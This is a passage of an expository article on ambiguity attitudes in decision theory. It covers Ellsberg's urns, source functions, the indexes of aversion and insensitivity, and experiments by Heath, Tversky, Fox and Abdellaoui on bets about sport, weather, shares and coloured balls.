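# Source functions and whether attitudes to ambiguity differ across sources of uncertainty

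## Sources of uncertainty, source functions and the two parts of an ambiguity attitude

Economists say a choice involves risk when the person making it knows the probabilities of the events it depends on, as in roulette, and ambiguity when she doesn't. Most choices outside a casino involve ambiguity. Nobody can look up the chance that a share will gain value this year, that a foreign city will be warm on a given day in May, or that a stranger will return a favour. A person's ambiguity attitude is the difference between how she bets on such events and how she would bet on them if she knew their probabilities.

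Many studies have measured a person's attitude to ambiguity as a single number, their general degree of dislike for unknown probabilities. In the early 1990s the psychologist Amos Tversky and his co-authors instead grouped events by the source of their uncertainty. A source is a group of events that the same mechanism generates, such as draws from one urn or the price of one share, and a person may treat one source quite differently from another. For example, investors favour domestic over foreign shares by more than their beliefs or tastes seem to explain, a pattern called home bias. A general dislike of unknown probabilities cannot explain this preference, because neither kind of share has known probabilities.

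### Ellsberg's two urns

The research goes back to 1961, when the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. The unknown urn holds 100 red and black balls, and the person has no information about their ratio, so anywhere from 0 to 100 could be red. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A bet pays $100 if the person draws the colour she bet on and nothing otherwise. Ellsberg asked four questions. Two offered a choice of colour, one for each urn. The other two offered a choice of urn, one for a bet on red and one for a bet on black.

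People typically did not care which colour they bet on within either urn. Most preferred the known urn whether they were betting on red or black, a small minority preferred the unknown urn both times, and some were indifferent throughout. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, as he acknowledged, but others found the same pattern. John Chipman had already run an almost identical experiment, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that William Fellner discovered the two-urn pattern independently in 1961.

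If people bet on whatever they consider more likely, no single set of probabilities fits the majority's answers. Preferring red from the known urn means that the probability of red in the unknown urn is below one half, and preferring black from the known urn means the same for black. But every ball in the unknown urn is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. The minority's answers also lead to a contradiction, because both probabilities would exceed one half.

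This was a problem for the leading theory of the day. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown that anyone whose choices obey a few plausible axioms behaves as if she attached a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility. Ellsberg reported that a number of sophisticated people, Savage among them, broke the axioms in examples of this kind and still wanted to break them on reflection. If people first saw a sample of two balls from the unknown urn, one red and one black, they were somewhat less reluctant to draw from it, but the pattern remained. Ellsberg concluded that choices depend on the quality of the person's information about the likelihoods, which he called its ambiguity, as well as on the payoffs and the likelihoods themselves.

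Ellsberg's pattern does not describe everyone. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who divided a budget over three possible outcomes, one with a known probability of 1/3 and two whose unknown probabilities summed to 2/3. A model with a single set of equal probabilities fit the choices of 44.8 percent of them better, and a model with many possible probabilities fit better for 42.9 percent. Group averages therefore mix people who respond to ambiguity with people who hardly do.

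### One set of probabilities for each urn

Within each urn, people's choices fit a probability of one half for each colour, although Ellsberg thought that choices like these make it impossible to infer any probabilities for the events. People freely swap a bet on red for a bet on black within either urn, and refuse only to swap between urns. The contradiction arises from the further assumption that a probability of one half must be equally attractive in both urns.

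Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, credit the economists Soo Hong Chew and Jacob Sagi with seeing that one can drop this assumption and keep the probabilities. The two urns are then two sources, each with its own probabilities, and a person may give a probability of one half less weight for the unknown urn than for the known urn. Dimmock and his co-authors call the probabilities within an ambiguous source a-neutral, short for ambiguity-neutral, because an ambiguity-neutral version of the person would use them.

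*Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. Suppose someone finds a bet on red from the unknown urn exactly as good as a bet on red from an urn with 45 red balls in 100. By symmetry, the same holds for black. These figures make no sense as beliefs, because they add up to 0.90 instead of 1, but they are coherent if the person has a belief of 0.50 in each colour and is reluctant to bet on this urn.

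A source function can describe a person's attitude to a source only if an event's probability is the only feature that matters for betting within that source. Two events are exchangeable if a person is indifferent to swapping the prizes attached to them, whatever else the bet involves. A source is uniform if all its equally probable events are exchangeable. Coloured balls in an urn of unknown composition meet this condition almost by construction, since nobody has a reason to treat one colour differently from another. For share prices and temperatures, researchers have to test whether it holds.

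One physical mechanism can also fail the uniformity condition. Ellsberg's other famous example is a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People may judge red and black equally likely, at one third each, yet most would rather bet on red because they know how many red balls there are. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010), in *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty*, treat this urn as the best-known case of a non-uniform source and note that one can rebuild it by combining two uniform sources.

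### The source function

Abdellaoui and his co-authors turned the idea into a method of measurement. They start from the decision weight W(E), which expresses how willing a person is to bet on an event E. The weight is 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one, and it never falls when the event is expanded to include more possibilities. Unlike probabilities, the weights of an event and its complement need not add to 1.

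Within a uniform source S, events with the same probability have the same weight, so there must be a function that turns the one into the other: W(E) = w_S(P(E)). Here P(E) is the a-neutral probability, and w_S is the source function, specific to one person and one source. A bet that pays x if E happens and y otherwise, with x at least as large as y, then has the value

w_S(P(E))u(x) + (1 − w_S(P(E)))u(y),

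where u is the utility of money. Expected utility is the special case in which w_S(p) = p for every source.

Suppose a bet pays $100 if E happens and $20 if it does not. A person whose utility equals money gives E a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.47. Her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds as good as the bet, is 0.47 × 100 + 0.53 × 20 = $57.60, which is less than the bet's average payoff of $60.

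The formula separates tastes for money, beliefs about events, and the source function, which captures the rest. It covers only bets with two outcomes because most theories that depart from expected utility agree on these bets and differ only when there are three or more outcomes. A source function measured this way therefore does not depend on which of those theories is right.

### Matching probabilities

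A source function w_S reflects attitudes to both ambiguity and risk, because people distort known probabilities too, typically giving too much weight to small ones and too little to large ones. If someone gives a probability of one half a weight of 0.45 for both the unknown urn and a fair coin, the underweighting reflects her attitude to risk rather than an aversion to ambiguity.

Matching probabilities remove the overlap. The matching probability of an event E is the known chance m of winning a prize x that a person finds exactly as good as winning x if E happens. If w is her source function for known probabilities and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the bet on E is worth w_S(P(E))u(x) and the known chance is worth w(m)u(x). At indifference the two are equal, so u(x) cancels and w(m) = w_S(P(E)). The attitude to risk also drops out, because it affects both sides alike. In the case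 just described, w(m) = 0.45 gives m = 0.5, and the apparent aversion to ambiguity disappears. Dimmock and his co-authors proved that matching probabilities capture the ambiguity attitude without any measurement of utility or risk attitude.

Their procedure is simple enough for a survey. A respondent chooses between two boxes of 100 purple and yellow balls, one with a known mixture and one without, and wins €15 if a purple ball is drawn. If she picks the known box when it has 50 purple balls, the next question offers it with only 25. If she then switches to the unknown box, the number goes up, and so on until she is indifferent or has answered six questions. With ten colours instead of two, the same procedure covers events much less or more likely than one half, and one person can easily be ambiguity seeking for the unlikely events and ambiguity averse for the likely ones. Someone who finds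 one unknown colour in ten as good as 14 known balls in 100 has a matching probability of 0.14 for an event of probability 0.1, and so is ambiguity seeking. Someone who finds nine unknown colours in ten only as good as 80 known balls has a matching probability of 0.8 for an event of probability 0.9, and so is ambiguity averse.

### Aversion and insensitivity

To summarise a whole curve, Abdellaoui and his co-authors fit a straight line, c + s·p, to the weights for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. At the two ends the weights are still 0 and 1, so the function jumps there; economists call this shape neo-additive. The line's slope and height yield two indexes:

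a = 1 − s, the index of insensitivity

b = 1 − s − 2c, the index of aversion

Index a measures how weakly the weights respond to changes in likelihood. It is 0 when a ten-point rise in probability adds ten points of weight, and 1 when the line is flat. Index b measures how far the weights lie below the probabilities on average, and negative values indicate seeking rather than aversion. The same formulas apply to a line through matching probabilities, where they describe attitudes to ambiguity alone. For a source function, which also includes risk attitude, b is usually called pessimism.

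In one illustration, Abdellaoui and his co-authors set c = 0.08 and s = 0.78, so that a = 0.22 and b = 0.06. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 then get weights of 0.158, 0.47 and 0.782. The weight falls short of the probability p by b/2 + a(p − 0.5). Aversion lowers every weight by the same amount, here 0.03. Insensitivity raises the weights of probabilities below one half and lowers those of probabilities above it, with a larger effect nearer 0 and 1. At 0.9 it accounts for 0.088 of the shortfall of 0.118.

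The table compares this line with two others, one with the same insensitivity but no aversion and one with the same aversion but no insensitivity. The figures are easiest to read as matching probabilities.

| Line | c | s | a | b | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.158 | 0.47 | 0.782 |
| Insensitivity only | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 0.812 |
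| Aversion only | −0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The person with only insensitivity does not dislike ambiguity on average. But she would give up a known 15 percent chance to bet on an ambiguous event of probability 0.1, and she would take a known 85 percent chance over an ambiguous event of probability 0.9. She seeks ambiguity for unlikely events and avoids it for likely ones, and both choices follow from the same flat line. Ellsberg predicted in 1962 that people would seek ambiguity when the event is unlikely, as Dimmock and his co-authors note, and many laboratory studies have since confirmed it.

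In the column for 0.5, the first and third lines both give 0.47, so a bet on one of two symmetric colours can reveal aversion but not insensitivity. An experimenter who used only likely events would find that the person with only insensitivity falls well short of 0.9, and would record her as averse. Studies that use different ranges of likelihood can therefore disagree about how averse people are even when the people are alike.

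Baillon and his co-authors regard aversion as motivational, a matter of liking or disliking a source, and insensitivity as cognitive, a failure to tell levels of likelihood apart. A completely insensitive person treats every uncertain event as fifty-fifty. In models where a person considers many probabilities possible, the insensitivity index a can be read as the amount of ambiguity she perceives. Baillon and his co-authors prefer the wider term "insensitivity" because it also varies with cognitive ability.

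Ambiguity indifference and ambiguity neutrality are different, though much of the literature treats them as the same. The person with insensitivity only is ambiguity indifferent, because overall she finds the unknown source neither better nor worse than a known one. She is not ambiguity neutral, because ambiguity changes most of her choices. With her slope of 0.78, raising the chance of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.078 to its weight, while raising it from 0.9 to certainty adds 0.188, so she will undervalue precautions that only reduce a danger and overvalue those that eliminate it.

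### Keeping beliefs apart from attitudes

Symmetry determines beliefs about draws from an urn but not about natural sources of uncertainty, so a preference for betting on a natural source may reflect a belief about what will happen rather than an attitude to ambiguity.

An investor may prefer betting that a domestic share will rise to betting that a foreign share will, even if her attitude to ambiguity is the same for both sources. Suppose she weights both by the same line, 0.08 + 0.78p, but thinks the probability of a rise is 0.6 for the domestic share and 0.5 for the foreign one. Her weights for a rise are then 0.548 and 0.47, and the difference comes from her beliefs, not from a preference for the domestic source. If she bets that a share will not rise, her weights are 0.392 for the domestic share and 0.47 for the foreign one, so she prefers the foreign bet. For each share the two weights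 add up to 0.94, and the shortfall from 1, which is 0.06, is index b, whatever probabilities she assigns.

Source preference in the strict sense means preferring one source to another by more than beliefs explain. Baillon and his co-authors give the example of a manager who thinks parts from a local and a foreign supplier are equally likely to fail but still strictly prefers the local supplier because it is familiar. Under their formal definition, a person prefers source C to source A if, whenever she is equally willing to bet on an event from C and an event from A, she is at least as willing to bet on the complement of the C event as on the complement of the A event.

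Index a, which measures insensitivity, is harder to separate from beliefs. Suppose the investor gives a weight of 0.47 to "the share will rise" and 0.40 to "the share will rise by more than 5 percent". If she thinks the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.41, her slope is about 0.78 and her insensitivity about 0.22. If she thinks they are 0.5 and 0.3, the slope is 0.35 and the insensitivity 0.65. The same weights therefore fit both a fairly sensitive person and a very insensitive person who thinks a large rise is less likely.

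Researchers have separated ambiguity attitudes from beliefs in several ways. Some use only symmetric urns. Abdellaoui and his co-authors repeatedly split the range of a share index or a temperature into parts on which a person is equally willing to bet, and infer her probabilities from these choices. A later method, the belief hedge, combines bets on events and their complements so that beliefs cancel out and don't need to be measured.

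### What it means for attitudes to differ

Even after beliefs are controlled for, the claim that ambiguity attitudes differ across sources can mean several things, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

The claim that attitudes to ambiguity differ across sources can mean that averages differ, so that the typical person is more averse, or less sensitive, for foreign temperatures than for an urn. It can also mean that people's ranking changes. Suppose two people have aversion indexes of 0 and 0.20 for an urn. If their indexes for a share are 0.10 and 0.30, average aversion is higher but their order is the same, and an analyst could still use the urn measurements to predict who will be the more cautious investor. If their indexes for the share are 0.20 and 0, the average is unchanged but the urn measurements are misleading about both people. Correlations across sources address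 the question of rank, but measurement error weakens a correlation even when the underlying attitudes are the same, so a low correlation does not by itself show that people change their attitude with the source.

Source preference is a difference in aversion between sources, and source sensitivity is a difference in how strongly a person responds to likelihood. Suppose again that a person has insensitivity a = 0.22 and aversion b = 0.06 for a familiar source, which gives weights of 0.158 and 0.782 for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. If an unfamiliar source raises only aversion, to 0.16, the weights fall to 0.108 and 0.732, and the person avoids that source at every level of likelihood. If it raises only insensitivity, to 0.42, the weight for the likely event still falls, to 0.702, but the weight for the unlikely event rises to 0.238. She would then avoid the foreign share when a gain is likely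 and choose it when a gain is unlikely. Baillon and his co-authors expect unfamiliar stocks to produce this preference for unlikely gains, and they note that current thinking in the literature is the opposite.

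## Bets on sport, politics and weather in the experiments of the 1990s

Thirty years after Ellsberg, most experiments on ambiguity still used urns, or told people a probability and varied how sure of it they should feel. The psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky doubted that the results would carry over to events whose chances people judge for themselves, such as the winner of a football game. Some older findings supported their doubt. In 1971 William Howell had people throw a dart at a target and spin a roulette wheel, and they won only if they succeeded at both. He varied how much of the difficulty lay in each task while keeping the overall chance of winning the same. Someone averse to ambiguity should want the uncertainty to come from the wheel, because its odds are known, but in 87 percent of the choices people preferred to rely on their skill.

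### Betting on one's own judgment

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, proposed the competence hypothesis, which is that people who judge two bets equally likely to win prefer the one on a subject they feel knowledgeable about. How competent they feel depends on what they know relative to what anyone could know. On this view, people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn because somebody could know its composition and they don't.

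Heath and Tversky explained people's preferences among these bets by credit and blame. An expert who wins a bet on football can take the credit, and if she loses she can call the result an upset. A novice gets little credit for winning, because she was only guessing, and she looks ignorant if she loses. Bets on pure chance bring little credit or blame, so people should like them less than bets on subjects they know well and more than bets on subjects they don't.

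In the first experiment, 55 students answered four-option general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer they chose, from 25 percent for a guess to 100 percent. They then chose between betting that the answer was right and playing a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. About half of them played some of their chosen bets for money. These paid students bet on their own answer 29 percent of the time when they were at most 50 percent confident, 42 percent when their confidence was between 50 and 75 percent, and 55 percent when it was higher. Among the unpaid students, the share rose more steeply, from 22 to 69 percent.

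Students favoured their own answer when it was probably right and the lottery when that answer was probably wrong. A general aversion to ambiguity would have made the lottery more popular at every level of confidence, and insensitivity to likelihood would have led them to do the reverse. But confidence and knowledge go together in a quiz, since an answer given with 30 percent confidence is mostly a guess.

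To separate the two, Heath and Tversky also asked people to rate their knowledge. Students predicted 14 football games a week for five weeks, and 100 volunteers at the 1988 Republican convention judged how likely George Bush was to carry each of 13 states. In both groups, people with the same judged probability bet on their own prediction more often when they rated their knowledge as high. Football games are therefore not a uniform source, because knowledge as well as probability affects the willingness to bet on them. The result also held in a third experiment, in which 108 students answered open questions such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. When they thought their guess was more likely wrong than right, they chose it over the matched lottery 61 percent of the time in fields they knew and 36 percent of the time in fields they didn't.

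The fourth experiment compared three sources within each person. Heath and Tversky picked students who rated themselves strong in politics and weak in football, or the reverse, and 23 took part. The students predicted 20 state results in the 1988 presidential election and 20 football games, under a payment rule that rewarded accurate probabilities. They then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: one on their strong field, one on their weak field, and one on a draw from a box of numbered chips. The average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.64 for the strong field, 2.12 for the chips and 2.23 for the weak field. The chips would have won 69 percent of the time and the strong-field bets only 60 percent, so betting on the strong field cost about 15 percent of expected earnings.

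All four experiments relied on people's stated probabilities. If a student is surer of her football predictions than she says, she will prefer them to the matched lottery without any special liking for football. One result from the quiz fits this reading. When the bet was that the chosen answer was wrong, students took it over the matched lottery only 40.5 percent of the time, whatever their confidence. So the highly confident ones tended to like betting on their answer and to dislike betting against it, as they would if they had understated their confidence. Heath and Tversky instead concluded that people like to bet on their beliefs and not against them. They also noted that people were more overconfident in their strong field. But this does not rule out understated confidence, because a stated probability can be higher than the facts justify and still lower than what the person believes.

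Their fifth experiment avoided the problem because participants did not have to state probabilities. Sixty-eight students named the sure amount they valued as much as a bet paying $15 if a statement was true. Some priced a bet that the air distance between New York and San Francisco is more than 2,500 miles, and others priced a bet that it is less. Two more groups priced bets on opposite statements about the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. Averaging the prices of bets on a statement and its opposite should roughly cancel out the effect of beliefs about which is true. Across 12 such sets, the average price was $7.12 for familiar topics and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones, a premium of nearly 20 percent.

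The students valued a coin toss for $15 at $7.00, so the familiar bets were worth hardly more to them than the coin toss, and the unfamiliar bets were worth much less. In the ranking experiment, by contrast, bets on the strong field were clearly more popular than bets on the chips, and bets on the weak field were only slightly less popular. The pricing results are more reliable because beliefs cannot easily explain them, and they suggest that people dislike betting on unfamiliar subjects more than they like betting on familiar ones.

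Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) noted that most tests of the competence hypothesis had not separated ambiguity, personal control, and whether the missing information concerned chance or the person betting. In three experiments that did, competence and ambiguity aversion had separate effects. People preferred an unambiguous chance bet to an ambiguous bet on their own ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about that ability.

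### Clear and vague bets, together and apart

In most of these experiments, people considered a familiar bet and a less familiar one together. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, argued that this comparison produces ambiguity aversion. They thought that someone who looks at a vague bet on its own estimates its chance of winning and pays little attention to how good her information is. If she sees it next to a clearer bet, or thinks of people who know more than she does, the contrast makes it less attractive. They called this the comparative ignorance hypothesis.

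One of their studies used two bags of 100 red and black chips, one with 50 of each colour and one with an unknown mixture. They asked 141 Stanford undergraduates for the most they would pay for a ticket that won $100 if a draw came out a certain way. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, give the average prices:

| | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
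| Same students priced both tickets | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Separate groups priced one ticket each | $17.94 | $18.42 |

The students who saw both tickets paid $9.49 more for the known bag. The gap vanished when separate groups each priced one ticket. Seeing both tickets raised the price of the known bag by $6.40 and lowered that of the unknown bag by $3.57. Fox and Tversky found the same pattern with bets on the temperature of a familiar and an unfamiliar city. People valued bets on the familiar city more highly only when they priced both.

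If this is right, it complicates any study that measures attitudes to several sources in the same person. Someone who prices a domestic share and a foreign share in one session is comparing them, and the comparison may cause part of the aversion to the foreign share. The result is not evidence about insensitivity, however, because a bet on one of two symmetric colours cannot reveal it.

In later experiments, the price gap between known and unknown bets did not disappear completely when people evaluated only one bet. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found a larger gap when people evaluated the two bets together, as Fox and Tversky would expect, but people who evaluated only one bet also paid less for the unknown one. Chow and Sarin concluded that the original result was more fragile than Fox and Tversky had supposed.

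Arlo-Costa and Helzner asked 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University to price a $55 bet on a black chip, and the first question of each questionnaire involved only one bag. The average price was $15.33 for the known bag and $5.42 for the unknown one in one pair of groups, and $13.65 and $6.40 in another. These gaps are very large for separate evaluation, but each discussion section of a philosophy course received one version of the questionnaire, so differences between sections could account for some of them. Dolan and Jones (2004), in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, also found no support for comparative ignorance when 93 people valued bets with a range of likelihoods. By contrast, *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments*, which extended the question to market outcomes, supported comparative ignorance.

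Part of the disagreement is hard to settle because Fox and Tversky defined a comparison by what a person has in mind. Someone who sees only the unknown bag may think of a 50–50 bag by herself, especially if she has met the puzzle before. Aversion in separate evaluation therefore does not refute the hypothesis, and separate evaluation cannot guarantee a fair test of it. The more modest claim that direct comparison enlarges the gap has held up best.

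Fox has since revised the idea. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose that people dislike betting when they feel relatively ignorant only to the extent that they see the uncertainty as knowable in principle rather than random.

### Formal tests of preference and sensitivity

Heath and Tversky's pricing experiment controlled for beliefs by using both sides of each statement. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, turned that device into the definition of source preference given in the previous section, and added one for sensitivity. In terms of decision weights W, and for gains, a person prefers source 𝒜 to source ℬ if, for any event A from 𝒜 and B from ℬ,

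W(A) = W(B) implies W(not A) ≥ W(not B).

Suppose a student finds $100 if San Francisco reaches 65 degrees tomorrow exactly as good as a 40 percent chance of $100. She also prefers $100 if the city stays below 65 degrees to a 60 percent chance of $100. If she treated temperature and chance alike, her first answer would imply a probability of 0.40 for reaching 65 degrees, and she would find the second pair of bets equally good, whatever her attitude to risk. Her choice therefore reveals a preference for San Francisco temperature over chance. For losses, the inequality in weights is reversed, because a person who prefers a source gives its bad outcomes less weight.

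Source sensitivity takes two conditions, because a person can be insensitive near impossibility and near certainty. Let A₁ and A₂ be events from source 𝒜 that cannot both happen, and B₁ and B₂ likewise from ℬ. A person is less sensitive to ℬ than to 𝒜 if

- W(A₁) = W(B₁) and W(A₂) = W(B₂) imply W(A₁ or A₂) ≥ W(B₁ or B₂), and
- W(not A₁) = W(not B₁) and W(not A₂) = W(not B₂) imply W(neither A₁ nor A₂) ≤ W(neither B₁ nor B₂).

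Tversky and Wakker exclude cases in which the combined event is nearly certain (for the upper condition) or the remaining event is nearly impossible (for the lower one).

A student might find a bet that Beijing will be below 50 degrees as good as a known 20 percent chance of winning, and a bet on 50 to 60 degrees as good as a known 30 percent chance, but a bet on "below 60" only as good as a known 40 percent chance. If she were as sensitive to Beijing's weather as to known odds, she would find that last bet as good as a 50 percent chance. Each separate bet gains extra value because it makes an impossible win possible, and the combined bet gains that extra value only once.

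The other condition concerns reductions from certainty. She finds "not below 50" as good as an 80 percent chance and "not between 50 and 60" as good as 70 percent. Ruling out the first range lowers her value by 20 points and ruling out the second lowers it by 30, but ruling out both, which leaves "60 or above", lowers it by only 40, to 60 percent. By both conditions, she is less sensitive to Beijing's weather than to chance. But she has no preference between the two sources, because her values for each event and its opposite add up to 100 percent. For instance, she values "below 50" at 20 percent and "not below 50" at 80 percent.

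Tversky and Wakker stress that the two properties are logically independent. A person who prefers one source may be more sensitive to it, less sensitive, or neither. They also note that combining events can sometimes remove vagueness. If an urn holds red and green balls in unknown proportion, numbered from 1 to 100, then "even and red" and "even and green" are both vague, but "even" has a known probability of one half. The sensitivity measures can mislead in such cases, because the combined bet has a known probability and the separate bets do not.

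### Basketball, the Super Bowl, share prices and temperature

Tversky and Fox (1995), in *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, applied these ideas to six sources: draws from an urn of known composition, the points difference in a basketball playoff game and the 1992 Super Bowl, the weekly change in the Dow Jones index, and the temperatures in San Francisco and Beijing. They estimated decision weights for each person and summarised them by comparing bets on separate events with bets on the combined event.

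The summary uses two measures, defined for events A and B that cannot both happen. D = W(A) + W(B) − W(A or B) measures the bonus at the impossible end, and D′ = 1 − W(not B) − [W(A or B) − W(A)] measures the corresponding loss at the certain end. Both are zero under expected utility. If the weights lie on the straight line c + s·p of the previous section, the probabilities cancel and leave D = c and D′ = 1 − c − s. For example, if c = 0.08 and s = 0.78, events of probability 0.2 and 0.3 have weights of 0.236 and 0.314, and their combination has a weight of 0.47, so D is 0.08, the value of c. D + D′ then equals the insensitivity index a, and D′ − D equals index b, which measures aversion or pessimism.

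The table gives the median results that Tversky and Wakker report, where d and d′ are each person's averages of D and D′. The last column is the difference between the two medians, so it only approximates the typical person's index b.

| Study | Source | d | d′ | Sensitivity s | d′ − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 1 | Basketball | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.61 | −0.02 |
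| 1 | San Francisco temperature | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Chance | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2 | Super Bowl | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Dow Jones | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Chance | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 3 | San Francisco temperature | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| 3 | Beijing temperature | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

People were less sensitive to every natural source than to chance, by 0.08 to 0.30. Pessimism for natural sources differed from pessimism for chance by at most 0.07, and not in a consistent direction. Tversky and Fox also tested the two sensitivity conditions directly on people's choices. For all five natural sources, violations of equal sensitivity were significantly more often in the expected direction than in the opposite direction.

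Preferences between sources did vary. The participants in the temperature study, Stanford students who lived near San Francisco, preferred betting on San Francisco's temperature to betting on chance, and preferred chance to Beijing's temperature. Yet they were much less sensitive to changes in likelihood when betting on San Francisco's temperature than when betting on chance. This is the clearest case in the early work of people preferring a source to chance while being less sensitive to it, and it makes "people dislike ambiguity" a poor summary even of the 1990s evidence. The early experiments are known for showing differences in aversion, which fits the competence studies, but in Tversky and Fox's data the differences in sensitivity are larger and more regular. Those differences are mainly between chance and the other sources; sensitivity differs by only 0.08 between San Francisco and Beijing.

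For 32 of the 40 participants in the second study, average sensitivity to the Super Bowl and the Dow Jones was lower than sensitivity to chance. The correlation between the two sensitivities was 0.53, so people who responded weakly to known probabilities also tended to respond weakly to uncertain events, but the correlation is too weak for one measure to replace the other.

### Judged probabilities and the two-stage model

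Low sensitivity can arise in two places. A person may have sensible beliefs and give them flattened weights, or the beliefs themselves may be flattened. Tversky and his co-authors came to put much of it in the beliefs. In the two-stage model, a person first judges how probable an event is and then weights that judgment as she would weight a known probability:

W(E) = w(q(E)),

where q(E) is the probability she states and w is her weighting function for risk. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, tested the model with bets on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and on economic indicators in a simulated economy. They assumed that w has the shape familiar from choices with known odds, and that q follows support theory, a psychological account of probability judgment in which the parts of an event can get more probability in total than the whole.

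Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, found that professional options traders priced bets with known odds at their expected value, so that w(p) = p. But their prices for bets on future share values violated expected utility in the usual way, with extra weight on changes from impossible to possible and from possible to certain. Fox and his co-authors attributed this to the traders' judged probabilities. If a trader gives a probability of 0.30 to one price range, 0.25 to the next, and 0.45 to the two together, her decision weights equal these probabilities, and D is 0.10. An analyst who assumed that her judged probabilities were additive would attribute the 0.10 to her decision weights and conclude that she was insensitive to that source. Wu and Gonzalez (1999), in *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty*, combined both effects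 by applying a curved weighting function to subadditive judged probabilities.

With a single function w for all sources, the model cannot account for source preference. It implies that bets on two events with the same judged probability are equally attractive, but Heath and Tversky's students ranked such bets differently depending on the field. One can fix this by letting the second stage vary with the source, as Kilka and Weber did in 2001 for domestic and foreign shares.

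The reliance on stated probabilities is harder to repair. People's choices need not follow the probabilities they state, and those probabilities change easily. Heath and Tversky asked people to imagine that they were insurers whose best estimate of the chance of a defective product was 0.01, and to say whether their next estimate would be higher, lower or the same. Among those told that they felt confident in the estimate, 45 percent expected a higher one; among those told that they felt very uncertain, 75 percent did. When the estimate was 0.90, 29 percent of the confident group and 58 percent of the uncertain group expected a lower one. Doubt about an estimate moved people's beliefs towards the middle of the probability range. Heath and Tversky concluded that some of the ambiguity seeking that others had reported for unlikely gains might be a change in belief rather than a liking for ambiguity.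 The same change in belief could distort any measure of insensitivity that assumes people believe the probabilities they state or are given.

Stated probabilities also make a poor benchmark because they need not add up to 1. If a person's judgments for five temperature ranges sum to 1.2, her judgments for the same ranges merged into two may sum to 1, in which case her measured attitude depends on how finely the experimenter divided the scale. Abdellaoui and his co-authors instead infer probabilities from choices. These probabilities add up to 1 by construction, and any failure to distinguish levels of likelihood appears in the source function.

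## Measuring source functions with two urns of coloured balls (2011)

Coloured balls are the easiest material for trying out this method because symmetry determines the probabilities. Abdellaoui and colleagues therefore began with a variant of Ellsberg's two urns and measured two source functions for each of 67 students, one for known and one for unknown probabilities.

The known urn held eight balls, one each in red, blue, yellow, black, green, purple, brown and cyan. The unknown urn also held eight balls in these colours, but some colours could appear several times and others not at all. With eight colours instead of Ellsberg's two, the researchers could vary the number of winning colours from one to seven. This gave them bets at seven levels of likelihood, so they could measure sensitivity as well as aversion.

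Each student worked through 26 series of choices. Within a series, the bet stayed the same while the sure amount offered in its place went up. If a student preferred the bet to €20 but preferred €21 to the bet, her certainty equivalent was the midpoint, €20.50. The researchers told the students at the start that one of each student's choices, picked at random, would be played for real.

### Are the colours interchangeable?

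The method works only if each urn is a uniform source, but a student might have a lucky colour, or suspect that the unknown urn holds few brown balls. For the unknown urn, the researchers therefore compared the certainty equivalents of €25 bets on different events that covered the same number of colours. They used four pairs of colours, two sets of four, and three single colours picked at random for each student.

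The differences were no larger than chance would produce. The p-values, which give the probability of differences at least this large if the colours were interchangeable, were 0.335 for single colours, 0.245 for pairs and 0.824 for sets of four. Group comparisons can miss favourite colours that vary from student to student, so the researchers also checked each student separately. They rejected interchangeability for only one, subject 52, and dropping this student did not change the conclusions. For everyone else they took the a-neutral probability of an event with j colours to be j/8 in both urns.

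### Fitting utility with fifty-fifty bets

A certainty equivalent depends on both the weight of the event and the utility of money, so one bet is not enough to separate them. Suppose a student values a bet that pays €25 on four of the eight colours at €12.50. She may give the event a weight of 0.5 and have linear utility. She would also value the bet at €12.50 with a weight of 0.574 and the utility function (x/25)^0.8, under which each extra euro is worth slightly less than the last.

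Changing a bet's payoffs while keeping the event the same separates the two explanations, because the event's weight stays fixed. If the bet pays €25 if one of the four colours is drawn and €12.50 otherwise, the first explanation predicts a certainty equivalent of €18.75 and the second predicts €19.47.

Each student priced seven such bets for each urn, always on red, blue, yellow and black, with payoffs between €0 and €25. Abdellaoui and colleagues assumed a power function for utility, u(x) = (x/25)^r. For each student and urn, they chose the power r and the weight w_S(0.5) that best fit the seven certainty equivalents. Utility is proportional to money when r = 1 and flattens as the amount grows when r is below 1.

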